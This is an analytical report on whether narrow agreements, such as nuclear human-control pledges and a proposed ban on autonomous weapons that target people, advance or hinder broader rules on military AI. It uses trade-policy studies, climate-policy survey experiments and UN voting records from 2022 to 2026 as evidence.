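CNAS summarises research by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof on many historical weapons bans. She found that an existing treaty on a weapon may make later control more likely to succeed, unless technology makes the weapon more useful in the meantime. Anti-personnel mines did not become much more useful between 1980 and 1997, and studies in the 1990s questioned whether they had ever been of much use. Autonomous weapons are improving quickly, so negotiations that diplomats postpone could be harder when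 they return to them.

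## Statistical studies and experiments on partial measures in trade and climate policy

A few famous weapons treaties, most from around the end of the Cold War, cannot show what partial agreements do on average. Trade economists have much better data, because governments set tariffs on thousands of products, change them often and publish them, and a partial agreement usually covers only some of a country's products. In climate policy, researchers have run experiments on whether a small measure makes people less willing to support a large one. Results are mixed in both fields, and only some of them apply to weapons.

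### Building blocks or stumbling blocks

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) normally charge one another the same tariff on a given product, officially called the most-favoured-nation tariff and here called the general tariff. Under a preferential trade agreement, members charge one another less, often nothing, and charge everyone else the general tariff. In *Preferential Trade Agreements*, a survey of the research, Limão (2016) reports that the number of these agreements in force quadrupled between 1990 and 2010. Meanwhile, the WTO's worldwide round of talks, which began in 2001, still had no result when he wrote.

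In the early 1990s economists began to debate whether regional trade deals are "building blocks" for freer trade with everyone or "stumbling blocks" in its way. These terms correspond closely to stepping stones and ceilings. Theory allows both outcomes, so economists turned to data.

Crude comparisons are weak evidence of whether regional trade deals lead to general tariff cuts. One early study found that Latin American countries with regional deals had lower general tariffs after the Uruguay Round, the worldwide talks that ended in 1994. But those countries were opening their economies in the 1990s, and might have cut both regional and general tariffs without one cut causing the other.

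### The American and European results

Limão (2006), in *Preferential Trade Agreements as Stumbling Blocks for Multilateral Trade Liberalization*, dealt with this problem by comparing products within one country. Between the Tokyo Round of the 1970s and the Uruguay Round, some products came under a preferential deal with the United States and others did not, and he compared how far the country lowered its tariff ceilings on products in each group. The comparison excludes anything that moved all American tariffs together, such as a change of president.

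Small cuts in general tariffs may be a cause of the preferences rather than a result of them. A partner country gains most from a preference on products whose general tariff it expects to stay high, so it may ask for preferences on exactly those products. To address this, Limão predicted which products would get a preference from facts that such expectations should not affect, chiefly whether the partner already exported the product before the tariffs changed. According to his own later summary, the United States would have cut its general tariffs by twice as much without its preferential agreements.

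His explanation is *preference erosion*. Suppose the general tariff on shirts is 5 per cent, but one country can sell them to the United States duty-free. In return, its government helps with something unrelated to trade, such as stopping drug smuggling. If the United States cuts the general tariff to 1 per cent, the partner's advantage over its competitors falls from 5 points to 1, and it has less reason to help. If the partner had been paying 3 per cent, the United States could have protected the advantage by lowering both tariffs. The problem should therefore arise only when the preferential tariff is already zero. *Preferential trade agreements: building blocks or stumbling blocks*, a case study of American imports, finds the effect only for goods with a preferential tariff of zero, as this explanation predicts.

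Karacaovali and Limão (2008), in *The Clash of Liberalizations*, found that the European Union cut general tariffs almost twice as much on goods outside preferential deals as on goods inside them. The difference was about 1.4 percentage points, which is large for goods whose general tariff averaged 4.7 per cent. They found no such effect when countries joined the EU outright. The EU can pay its own members directly, so it does not need tariffs to reward them.

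They also give an example of officials using a partial deal to argue against a wider reform. In 2000 the European Commission rejected a cut of about 25 per cent in its price support for sugar. It argued that African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, some of which sold sugar to the EU on preferential terms, would lose 250 million euros. The Commission may have had other reasons to protect European sugar, but the preferences gave it one that was easier to defend in public.

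Comparing tariffs across products has a weakness that better statistics cannot fully remove. If American negotiators had a target for their total tariff cuts and shifted cuts from goods with preferences to other products, tariffs on the goods with preferences would look too high even though the preferences had not slowed liberalization overall. The method is therefore more reliable for showing where the cuts fell than for estimating how much would have been cut without the preferences.

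### The Latin American result

Estevadeordal, Freund and Ornelas (2008), in *Does Regionalism Affect Trade Liberalization Towards Non-Members?*, found the opposite. They collected tariffs for ten Latin American countries and 100 industries from 1990 to 2001, partly from agreements available only on paper, and tested whether a cut in a country's preferential tariff in one year predicted a change in its general tariff the next. Their model controlled for each country's overall policy in each year and for lasting differences between its industries.

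In free trade areas, a cut of one percentage point in the preferential tariff led to a cut of almost 0.2 points in the general tariff a year later. The average general tariff in the data was 15.2 per cent. If a country with that tariff on a product gets 23 per cent of its imports from its free trade partners and lets them sell the product duty-free, the estimates imply that it will lower the general tariff by about 3.1 points the following year.

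The reason is that a trade preference can cost the country that grants it money. Suppose the cheapest foreign supplier sells a machine for $100 and the general tariff is 15 per cent, so buyers pay $115. A partner's machine costs $110. Once the partner's goods enter duty-free, buyers switch to them and save $5, but the government loses $15 in revenue, which leaves the country $10 worse off. If the government then lowers the general tariff to 9 per cent, the first machine costs $109 and buyers switch back, so the partial deal gives the government a reason to liberalize further.

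Estevadeordal and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that this is cause and effect:

- Past cuts in preferential tariffs predicted later cuts in general tariffs, but past general cuts did not predict preferential ones.
- The result survived when they used the partners' tariff cuts to predict the country's own.
- The effect disappeared in customs unions, whose members are supposed to set one common tariff towards outsiders. If a general enthusiasm for free trade had driven both kinds of cut, it should have shown up in customs unions as well.

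Limão describes a 2014 re-test by Crivelli that weakened this finding. Using the same data, Crivelli first reproduced the original result. But when she allowed for pressures that hit a given industry in every country in the same year, such as a fall in world steel prices, the average effect was no longer statistically significant. It remained only for products whose general tariff had started above average, where each point of preference was associated with a cut of about 0.18 points.

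### Why the studies disagree

Starting tariffs explain part of the disagreement. The figures in the first four rows below come from Limão, and those in the last row from Estevadeordal and colleagues.

| Importer | Typical general tariff | Effect of preferences on general tariffs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 7%, before the Uruguay Round | Cuts would have been twice as large without them |
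| Japan | About 7%, before the Uruguay Round | Tariffs stayed 1.7 points higher |
| European Union | About 8%, before the Uruguay Round | Cuts were about half as large as on other goods |
| Canada | About 12%, before the Uruguay Round | No clear effect from most deals, and larger cuts from its deal with the United States and Mexico |
| Ten Latin American countries | About 15%, average for 1990 to 2001 | Larger cuts in free trade areas, none in customs unions |

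A country with high tariffs loses a lot when its buyers switch to a costlier partner, so it has reason to liberalize further. A country with low tariffs loses little this way, but it also has almost no preference to offer. Five rows alone would be weak evidence, but Crivelli found the same pattern across products. Limão counts it as one of only two robust findings in the field, along with the finding that customs unions have no effect. He took a side in the debate he is assessing, though this pattern does not especially favor his side.

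The purpose of the deals probably matters too. The United States and the EU often gave preferences to small countries in exchange for help on other matters, while Latin American governments mostly traded market access for market access. The studies also measure different decisions, since the American and European tariffs came out of worldwide bargaining, but the Latin American governments lowered theirs one by one. Another study, however, found that four Central American countries raised tariffs on outsiders after giving preferences to the United States.

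General rules can also lead to narrow ones. Fugazza and Robert-Nicoud (2010) found that after the Uruguay Round the United States was more likely to give duty-free access to products on which it had already cut its general tariff most. Someone who looked only at which products received both might mistakenly conclude that the duty-free access led to the general tariff cuts.

### Barriers that move elsewhere

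A ban on targeting people would cover only part of its subject. The closest trade evidence on such agreements is about how governments use the barriers that a tariff agreement does not cover, such as safety standards, licences and anti-dumping duties (extra duties on goods that foreigners sell too cheaply).

Some of this evidence shows displacement. When a customs union with the EU limited Turkey's tariffs on outsiders, Turkey became more likely to use other barriers. Limão also reports a study which found that trade agreements with anti-dumping rules reduced anti-dumping complaints between members by 33 to 55 per cent but increased those against outsiders by 10 to 30 per cent.

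Kuenzel and Sharma (2026) reach a more hopeful result. They find that preferential agreements, especially deep ones, are associated with fewer non-tariff barriers between members, and they suggest that partners resist new barriers in order to protect what they have gained. Countries also use fewer of these barriers against outsiders where partners supply a larger share of imports.

For weapons, this suggests asking who would notice displacement and object to it. An exporter that loses sales to a new safety standard knows within weeks, but a government may not learn for years that a rival's engineers have switched to weapons that a narrow ban does not cover, and it would have no grounds for complaint.

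### What the trade studies can say about weapons

The largest difference between trade policy and military AI is in measurement. Governments can raise or lower tariffs by measurable amounts. In the Latin American data, general tariffs rose in 22 per cent of the yearly observations and fell in 39 per cent. Human control over military AI has no such numerical scale, and states do not adopt a treaty on it separately for each of a hundred industries. A researcher could compare states' positions before and after a narrow agreement, but the states that signed would differ from those that refused in ways that no set of control variables would capture.

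The stumbling-block mechanism also applies poorly to military AI. It requires members to have a privilege that a wider rule would destroy. Neither a ban on targeting people nor a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches gives its members such a privilege, apart perhaps from some prestige. The American result is therefore poor evidence that either measure would prevent a wider rule, although the sugar case shows how easily a government can use a partial commitment as an excuse.

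A narrow military AI agreement might act roughly like a building block if it created extra work that a general rule would remove. For instance, an army might have to train crews and write procedures separately for weapons that require human control and weapons that do not. But the army could also avoid this extra work by leaving the narrow agreement, and the savings might be trivial compared with the military value of autonomy.

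The result for customs unions may be the most useful one. A member of a free trade area can lower its tariffs towards outsiders without asking anyone, but a member of a customs union has to consider its partners, and the helpful effect vanished in customs unions. The three original parties' veto over amendments to the 1963 test ban was a similar constraint when other states tried to extend it. A narrow agreement that lets each state accept stricter limits, or lets a majority negotiate them, should therefore be safer for supporters of a general rule than one that requires everybody's consent to go further.

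### Small climate measures and support for larger ones

Trade studies measure what governments do, so a different method is needed to test the worry that public pressure will ease once people hear that something has been done. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly choose which respondents hear about the small measure, then ask everyone about the large one. Because the assignment is random, any sizeable difference between the groups' answers is probably due to what they heard.

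*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) reports a survey of more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had saved electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. A randomly chosen group was asked to report what they had done to save energy. Those people were then less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the drop was larger among people who had done more. Everyone surveyed had lived through the same years of saving electricity, so the experiment measures the effect of being reminded of it.

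Other researchers tested a policy instead of a personal effort. The behavioural economist Richard Thaler, who helped invent the "nudge" (a light push that leaves people free to choose), had complained that nobody had evidence that nudges weaken support for stronger policies. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein designed the experiments in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* to test whether they do. The nudge was to enrol households in a green energy plan unless they opted out.

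In the researchers' first experiment, more than 70 per cent of participants supported a carbon tax when it was the only policy on offer, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Support for the tax was 55 per cent when participants could also choose the nudge. Five further experiments followed, and the effect also appeared among graduates of a public policy school, most of whom wrongly believed that the nudge would cut emissions more than the tax. The researchers think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply.

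The nudge no longer reduced support for the carbon tax when participants learned how little the nudge would achieve, or how the government could use the tax to lower other taxes. According to Carnegie Mellon University, people who learned of the nudge's small impact still supported it as much as before.

Later studies disagree about how common the problem is. Knook, Dorner and Stahlmann-Brown (2022), in *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*, found it again in New Zealand. According to Landcare Research, a New Zealand research institute, the survey covered 1,846 owners of small rural properties and gave some of them information about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste. Those people became less willing to support climate policy, while their support for policies to protect wildlife fell less. But *Moderating spillover* found that thinking about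 one's own green behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. Support fell only under particular conditions, one of which was that the policy's costs fell on individuals instead of industry.

That condition is mildly encouraging for a general human control rule. A carbon tax raises people's fuel bills, so they have a selfish reason to welcome an excuse not to support it. A rule on autonomous weapons would cost most people little or nothing. But voters in a country at war may believe that the rule would get more of their soldiers killed.

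Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a higher goal. The 1963 nuclear test ban did this in its preamble, and the campaign for a full ban still faded, though few people read preambles. Campaigners who followed this advice after winning a ban on using AI to target people would have to publicize what the ban leaves out while celebrating it. Governments that want no further rules would instead present the ban as complete.

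All of these experiments measure opinions within minutes of the treatment, but the argument about 1963 concerns years of activism. Surveys also count someone who mildly favours a rule the same as someone who will march for it. If a narrow agreement left public support at 55 per cent but led the organizers to quit, a poll would miss most of the damage. Finally, governments negotiate the treaties, and a fall in public support might influence a government in Vienna or Ottawa but would matter much less in Moscow or Beijing.

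### The missing experiment on weapons

No published survey experiment seems to have varied whether a partial arms control agreement already exists and then measured support for a broader one, for autonomous weapons or any others. Researchers could run one without much difficulty by dividing respondents at random into four groups and asking all of them whether their government should back a treaty requiring human control over every weapon that selects and engages its own targets.

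1. The first group would read a short description of autonomous weapons and nothing about any agreement.
2. The second would also read that states have just banned autonomous weapons that target people.
3. The third would read about the same ban, with an explanation that armies may still use autonomous weapons against vehicles and buildings, including those with people inside.
4. The fourth would read that the ban is a first stage and that states must negotiate rules for all other autonomous weapons by a fixed date.

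If support were lower in the second group than in the first, that would be evidence that a narrow ban makes the public less concerned. If support recovered in the third group, campaigners could limit the harm by explaining the gap, as the carbon tax experiments suggest. The fourth group would test whether a follow-on clause matters to ordinary people, which treaty history cannot settle. To measure willingness to act, the survey could end by inviting everyone to sign a real petition.

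The experiment should treat the narrow ban as already adopted, because that is the situation that worries supporters of a general rule. The carbon tax studies offered both policies at once, which is more like negotiating the narrow ban and the general rule together.

Smaller effects require larger samples. Detecting a fall from 70 to 55 per cent, with the usual 80 per cent chance of finding an effect that exists, takes about 160 people in each group. A fall from 70 to 65 per cent takes nearly 1,400 in each, or about 5,500 altogether. A polling company could supply that many members of the public, but not diplomats. A version for officials could reliably detect only a large effect, and officials who recognized the purpose of the questions might answer as their governments would wish.

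## Promises of human control over nuclear weapons use, 2022 to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states declared that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, or of any decision to use them. These declarations are the closest governments have come to a narrow agreement on military AI. None is legally binding, and the wording differs by state. The record is short, but it concerns military AI directly, unlike the evidence on tariffs or landmines, and much of it consists of governments explaining their own votes.

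### What governments promised

In 2021 an American commission on AI and national security recommended that countries affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, lists the statements that followed in its fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. In June 2022 Britain promised to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. Two months later it issued a joint statement with the United States and France.

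| Date | Text | What people are to control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Working paper by the United States, Britain and France | "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons | Statement of three governments' policy |
| February 2023 | First version of the US political declaration on military AI | The same | Proposal to other states, with this clause removed by November |
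| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action, from the REAIM summit in Seoul | The same | Non-binding, endorsed by more than 60 states |
| November 2024 | American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Biden and Xi | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | Political statement |
| December 2025 | General Assembly resolution 80/23 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding resolution, adopted by vote |
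| February 2026 | Indian statement to the Conference on Disarmament | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Statement of national policy |
| May 2026 | American report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop nuclear use | Report on national policy |
| May 2026 | Russian report to the same conference | Human judgement to play "a decisive role" | Report on national policy |

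The seventh state, Pakistan, endorsed the Seoul text and has urged all nuclear-armed states to accept the principle. Israel and North Korea do not appear on the Arms Control Association's list.

The 2022 wording is the broadest that any nuclear-armed state has accepted, because it covers both a decision and the information behind it. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, point to a second passage in the 2022 paper, on procedures that give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis. The passage does not mention AI, but it is relevant to the risk that AI speeds up warfare and leaves leaders less time to think.

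The United States then sought its allies' support. The February 2023 version of its political declaration contained the nuclear clause, but the version it opened for signature that November did not. Su and colleagues report that American officials had consulted allies and concluded that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". According to *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), Britain and France were among the 31 states that backed the shortened declaration, although both had accepted the same clause the year before. The shortened declaration kept general undertakings on legal reviews, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These states found it harder to agree on the narrow nuclear promise than on broad principles.

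The clause reappeared almost word for word at the Seoul summit. Four nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States) endorsed it there. China attended but did not endorse it. Kimball (2026), director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that by the next summit, in A Coruña in 2026, the series lacked American, Russian and Chinese support.

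American officials had also been pressing China and Russia to make the promise. On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was narrower than the 2022 text because it left out the information and advice that lead up to the decision. Russia did not make the promise until its report of May 2026, which described the decisive role of human judgement as "an immutable constant".

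Congress endorsed a version of the American promise in the defence act for 2025, and the new Trump administration told the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026 that it would keep a person in the loop "in all cases". But the conference produced no joint commitment. It ended without consensus, for the third time running, after the five nuclear-armed members insisted on removing any passage that committed them to start disarmament negotiations.

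The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI after their presidents met in September 2026. Shortly beforehand, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) had urged the two presidents to start talks on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. The new dialogue would be an obvious place to work out what their 2024 statement on human control requires, but agreeing to talk about AI does not oblige either government to raise nuclear command.

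### When AI gives the warning and a person gives the order

Suppose software that combines satellite and radar data reports, with 96 per cent confidence, that twelve missiles are 25 minutes from hitting a capital. A second program compares possible responses and ranks three of them. The president has six minutes to decide. She asks the duty general whether the system is reliable, he says it is, and she orders the top-ranked option.

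The president has kept the promise the United States and China made in 2024, because a person made the decision. She has also kept India's promise, and probably Russia's, since her judgement was decisive in the sense that nothing would have happened without it.

The 2022 wording is harder to apply. The warning was plainly "critical to informing" her decision, so it should have been under human control, with some human involvement. That could mean that an officer must be able to examine the sensor data and overrule the program before its report reaches the president, or only that an officer must see the report and pass it on. According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions that would settle this, and the major nuclear powers are not holding active talks on how to put the principle into practice.

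How much the difference matters depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it never misses a real attack but raises a false alarm once every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any given year is 1 in 1,000. Over a thousand such years there would be one real attack and a hundred false alarms, so about 99 in 100 alarms would be false. In a severe crisis, when the yearly chance of attack might be 1 in 10, an alarm would be roughly as likely to be real as false. The 96 per cent on the president's screen may measure only how closely the data resemble an attack, not how likely an attack is. All these numbers are invented, but nobody can measure the real ones well. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, note that there have been too few nuclear crises to train such systems properly.

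An officer who can check a warning independently adds much more safety than a president who cannot. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. His job was to assess the warning, and he had no power to order a launch. A government could replace every officer in his position with software and still keep a promise of human control that covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

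The ranked list causes a similar problem. Kimball warns of *automation bias*, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer's advice over their own judgement, and of leaders choosing from a menu that an algorithm has drawn up. The president in the example could have rejected all three options, but she would have had to think of a fourth in the time left. Staff officers have always drawn up such menus, but a president can ask an officer why he left something out, whereas a program may give a poor answer or none.

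In March 2026 the commander of American nuclear forces told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to his command's mission because they let it analyse very large amounts of data. Two months later, the US government repeated its promise to keep a person in the loop. The two statements are compatible because the promise allows the command to rely on AI for analysis.

The promises also leave out conventional weapons that could set off a nuclear war. An autonomous drone that hunts mobile nuclear missile launchers carries no nuclear warhead, so the promises don't cover it. Yet a government that saw its launchers being destroyed might fire the rest before losing them. A general human control rule would cover that drone, so even people who care only about nuclear risk have a reason to want one.

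### The 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command

In October 2025, Mexico gave the nuclear-armed states an opportunity to go further by proposing a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, computers and links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly noted the American and Chinese statement of 2024 and the Franco-British wording, and urged other governments to make similar declarations. It demanded human control and oversight over the whole command system, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect and, as far as their security allowed, to tell other governments how they were carrying them out.

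Mexico assured delegates that the resolution would create no new process and require no money, and Egypt complained that the sponsors had already given up much of the draft's ambition in seeking agreement. Although the request was modest, no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The First Committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research institute, lists France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States among the opponents and China, India and Pakistan among those abstaining. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament campaign that publishes the tallies, records that in a separate vote, eight states opposed even the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

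The governments' explanations are the best evidence on whether states cite a narrow promise in order to refuse more.

The United States, Britain and France come closest to treating the 2022 promise as a substitute for the resolution. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, they objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. In the next sentence they repeated their "long-standing commitment" to the 2022 wording. They didn't argue that this commitment made the resolution unnecessary, but they clearly used it to soften their refusal. The refusal is odd, because the 2022 promise already covers the information behind a decision, and the Assembly was urging new policies only from governments that had none. They may have disliked being asked to explain how they keep the promise, or objected to non-nuclear states making any demands about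 nuclear command.

India did something similar. According to a machine-made record, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, and then explained why India had abstained. The reasons given were that the subject was complex, that states did not share an understanding of the concepts, that AI might improve nuclear command, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. The delegate did not give India's promise as a reason for abstaining.

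In the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia's delegate called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what AI or human control meant. He argued that without shared definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. He also wanted nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter mainly among themselves, as part of wider talks on strategic stability. Russia did not rely on a promise of human control in making these objections. Seven months later, it published its own commitment, which does not define AI or human control.

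Supporters of the resolution used the promises in the opposite way. Australia, which voted in favour, welcomed the text's support for the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States. Mexico had based its draft partly on those commitments. This is how a stepping stone should work, with states that have no nuclear weapons taking wording that nuclear powers had accepted and asking for further commitments of the same kind. The nuclear powers declined, but they had to do so publicly, in response to a text that drew on their own commitments. The resolution may also have encouraged Russia to make its statement of May 2026, though a treaty conference at which governments report on their nuclear policies is enough to explain it.

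The Assembly's broader resolution on military AI shows less sign of a link to the nuclear promise. The United States voted for it in 2024 and against its successor in 2025. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American explanation of the vote against, in which the United States warned of "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. That argument did not involve the nuclear promise. Donald Trump had replaced Biden between the two votes, and his administration objected to many UN texts that earlier administrations had accepted.

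### Whether the nuclear wording has spread

The 2022 clause has been repeated only in other texts about nuclear weapons and in the nuclear paragraphs of broader texts. The Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action covers all military AI, but its version of the clause applies only to nuclear use. The GGE's draft elements on autonomous weapons use a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", that came from the GGE's own long argument over meaningful human control, not from the 2022 clause.

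Most of the borrowing seems to have gone from the autonomous weapons debate to the nuclear one. The Pentagon's definition of a human "in the loop" dates from 2012, a decade before the joint working paper. Pakistan and Iran have both applied the phrase "meaningful human control" to nuclear decisions. Su, Wan and colleagues conclude that talks on autonomous weapons have shaped the nuclear debate. So the nuclear promises may partly result from the campaign for a general rule.

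A government can easily promise human control of nuclear weapons without making the same promise for autonomous weapons, as the United States has done. It promises a person in the loop in all cases for nuclear weapons. For autonomous weapons, Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which may allow a weapon to choose its own target. Officials can defend the difference by pointing to how destructive a nuclear mistake would be, so accepting human control of nuclear weapons is less likely to make it embarrassing to refuse it for autonomous ones.

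In comments to the UN in December 2024, Russia described human control over weapons that use AI as an important constraint. But it opposed putting "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, on the grounds that the terms have no clear meaning in law. Its nuclear statement of 2026 avoids both phrases. Among governments that had recently made a nuclear statement, China came closest to making a general one. Its arms control white paper of November 2025 called for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. But China had already proposed in 2021 that every state set up a mechanism to ensure human responsibility for military AI, so its general position came before its nuclear promise with Biden.

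The promises contain almost no commitments to further steps. The American and Chinese leaders added only a general remark about considering risks carefully to their 2024 sentence. The states behind the US political declaration planned further meetings on it, but they had already removed its nuclear clause. The agenda item in the 2025 resolution comes closest to a commitment, but it provides only for another debate on nuclear command.

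Diplomatic attention to military AI has not fallen. In the two years after Biden and Xi met, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, and states held three days of informal exchanges on military AI, though Kimball calls those inconclusive. In the First Committee, 164 states voted in 2023 for a resolution requesting a report on autonomous weapons, and 163 voted in 2026 for one calling for negotiations. If the nuclear promises had persuaded many governments that the problem was being dealt with, fewer should have supported the stronger request. However, these are diplomats' votes and a poor guide to public pressure.

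### A first step or a free promise

There is a reasonable case for the Arms Control Association's view that the commitments are "meaningful first steps". Before 2024 the United States had been asking China for such a promise without getting it, so Washington learned something about Beijing's position from the statement, and Mexico could quote it a year later. A promise that requires no sacrifice now may also become hard to keep. If software comes to read warning data much faster than officers can, some generals will want to automate the response, and a government that has promised human control "in all cases" would have to break its word or openly abandon the promise.

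The opposing view is that these states gave up nothing because none of them planned to let a machine start a nuclear war. Their statements support this view, since the United States, Britain and France call their commitment long-standing and Russia calls its approach unchanging. If this view is right, the promises do little to make a general rule easier to accept. Outsiders also cannot check the promises, which matters most for Russia because the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation.

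Both views can be right about the promises, because a promise that requires no concession can still be worth having. They differ more on whether the promises make a general rule more likely, and on that question the positions of the states that made them are better evidence than their speeches. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* reports that in November 2023, a year before Biden and Xi met, Russia and India voted against the resolution and China abstained. By 2026 Russia was voting against negotiations, India had reservations about the GGE's wording on control, and China still wanted definitions first. The United States, which neither opposed the 2023 resolution nor abstained on it, voted against negotiations in 2026. France made the same nuclear promise as the United States, in the same document, and is a leading supporter of the two-tier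 approach.

No state that made a promise has visibly moved towards a general rule since, and one, the United States, has moved away. This is weak evidence against the view that narrow agreements lead to general rules. It is no stronger as evidence that they take the place of general rules, because the American change followed an election. Comparing these states with those that made no promise helps little, because the second group is only Israel and North Korea. Israel votes against negotiations, but so does Russia, which made a promise.

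States' existing preferences could also explain both their nuclear promises and their positions on autonomous weapons. A state that wants freedom to use AI, for example, would choose a nuclear promise it could keep without giving anything up, and would oppose the general rule with or without that promise. Four years of statements and votes from nine governments are not enough to tell whether the promises themselves had an effect. The evidence for an effect would be stronger if a government had changed its policy on conventional weapons and given its nuclear promise as the reason, or had told the GGE that nuclear promises made a general rule unnecessary. The explanations of vote from 2025 contain neither.

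## The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, 2019 to 2026

Nuclear-armed states promised human control individually, since each decides how to run its own arsenal. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have to bind far more countries, because many can build or buy a small armed drone that recognises a human shape. A few governments, a coalition of campaigners and the Red Cross want this ban. States have discussed it only in wider talks on autonomous weapons, which in 2026 produced a text without the ban.

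### Why people would be a special case

In 2019 Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises the development and use of weapons, published the paper *Targeting People*. The paper starts from the difference between what a sensor can detect and what the law of war requires an attacker to determine. A sensor detects outlines, heat or movement, and software compares them with a stored profile. The attacker must determine whether someone belongs to an armed force, is taking a direct part in the fighting at that moment, or is trying to surrender. Detecting a rifle is not enough to determine any of this, even when combined with data on the person's clothes, gestures and location.

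Article 36 compares autonomous weapons that target people with "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men who fitted a pattern associated with terrorism but whose names the attackers did not know. People approved each strike, but critics objected that the patterns matched the legal categories poorly and put civilian men of military age at greater risk than other civilians.

One reply is that an army could clear civilians out of an area before using the weapon there. Article 36 objects that this reverses the burden of proof. The law tells attackers to presume that a doubtful person is protected, but someone who stayed behind would in effect have to show a machine that she is not a target. Another reply is that better software will eventually recognise a surrendering soldier. Article 36 thinks legal judgement is not a calculation that software could take over. That may be right, but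 a program could make fewer mistakes than a frightened young soldier without exercising legal judgement, and the paper gives no error rates for programs or soldiers.

Its other main argument does not depend on the software's accuracy. A soldier with a lawful target in her sights may still decide not to fire, but when a weapon attacks whatever matches its profile, nobody makes that choice about the particular person it kills. A gunner who shells a trench does not consider each man in it either, though Article 36's definition of autonomous weapons suggests a distinction, because the gunner chooses a place and a time and the user of an autonomous weapon does not specify them. This is a difference of degree, since a munition confined to one trench for five minutes is not much different from a shell. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search a wide area for a long time. Limits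 on area and duration, which belong to a general human control rule, would address much of the same concern.

The argument also applies to people inside vehicles, because the driver of a truck gets no more individual consideration than a pedestrian. Article 36 accepts that many of its objections apply equally to weapons that attack objects, but it thinks those weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances, which states have yet to define.

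### A separate ban or part of a wider treaty

When Article 36 wrote, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had only suggested that ethical concerns "perhaps" ruled out autonomous weapons that target people. In May 2021 it dropped that qualification and recommended that states ban those weapons, ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and limit the targets, area, duration and circumstances of use for all others. In August 2026 the ICRC still favoured this combination rather than a separate ban.

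Article 36 warned in 2019 that governments might use the ban to avoid regulating anything else. It cited as an example a position paper that the German army published that October. The army was particularly concerned about autonomous weapons intended primarily for use against people, and suggested that prohibiting lethal ones would be enough to prevent undesirable systems. Its definition excluded weapons meant mainly for use against objects, weapons with several purposes, and weapons that apply "less-lethal" force to people. Article 36 supported a ban on targeting people but thought the army's proposal was much too narrow.

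This is the clearest case of a military body presenting the narrow ban as sufficient, but it did not settle German policy. Germany now supports the two-tier approach, and in August 2026 it joined a statement calling the GGE's draft a basis for negotiations.

### Testing the boundary

How much a ban would cover depends on what it means to target people. The test in the German army paper was a weapon's primary purpose, while the test in the Red Cross wording is what triggers the weapon, whatever its designers intended. A broader test, based on effects, would ban any autonomous attack likely to kill someone. The Holy See came closest to this on 31 August 2026. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript, it asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target human beings or that can be expected to cause incidental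 civilian deaths.

The Red Cross wording permits a munition that searches for vehicles, even if the attack will probably kill the driver. It is less clear whether it permits one that attacks only moving trucks. A moving truck nearly always has a driver, so a lawyer could argue that the presence of a person triggers the attack. The designers could reply that they programmed the munition to look for movement because a stationary truck may already be a wreck.

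A munition that homes in on a radar's signal is easier to classify, because a radio frequency does not represent a person. Even if operators are working in a cabin beside the antenna, both the German and the Red Cross tests would permit the attack, while the effects test would prohibit it.

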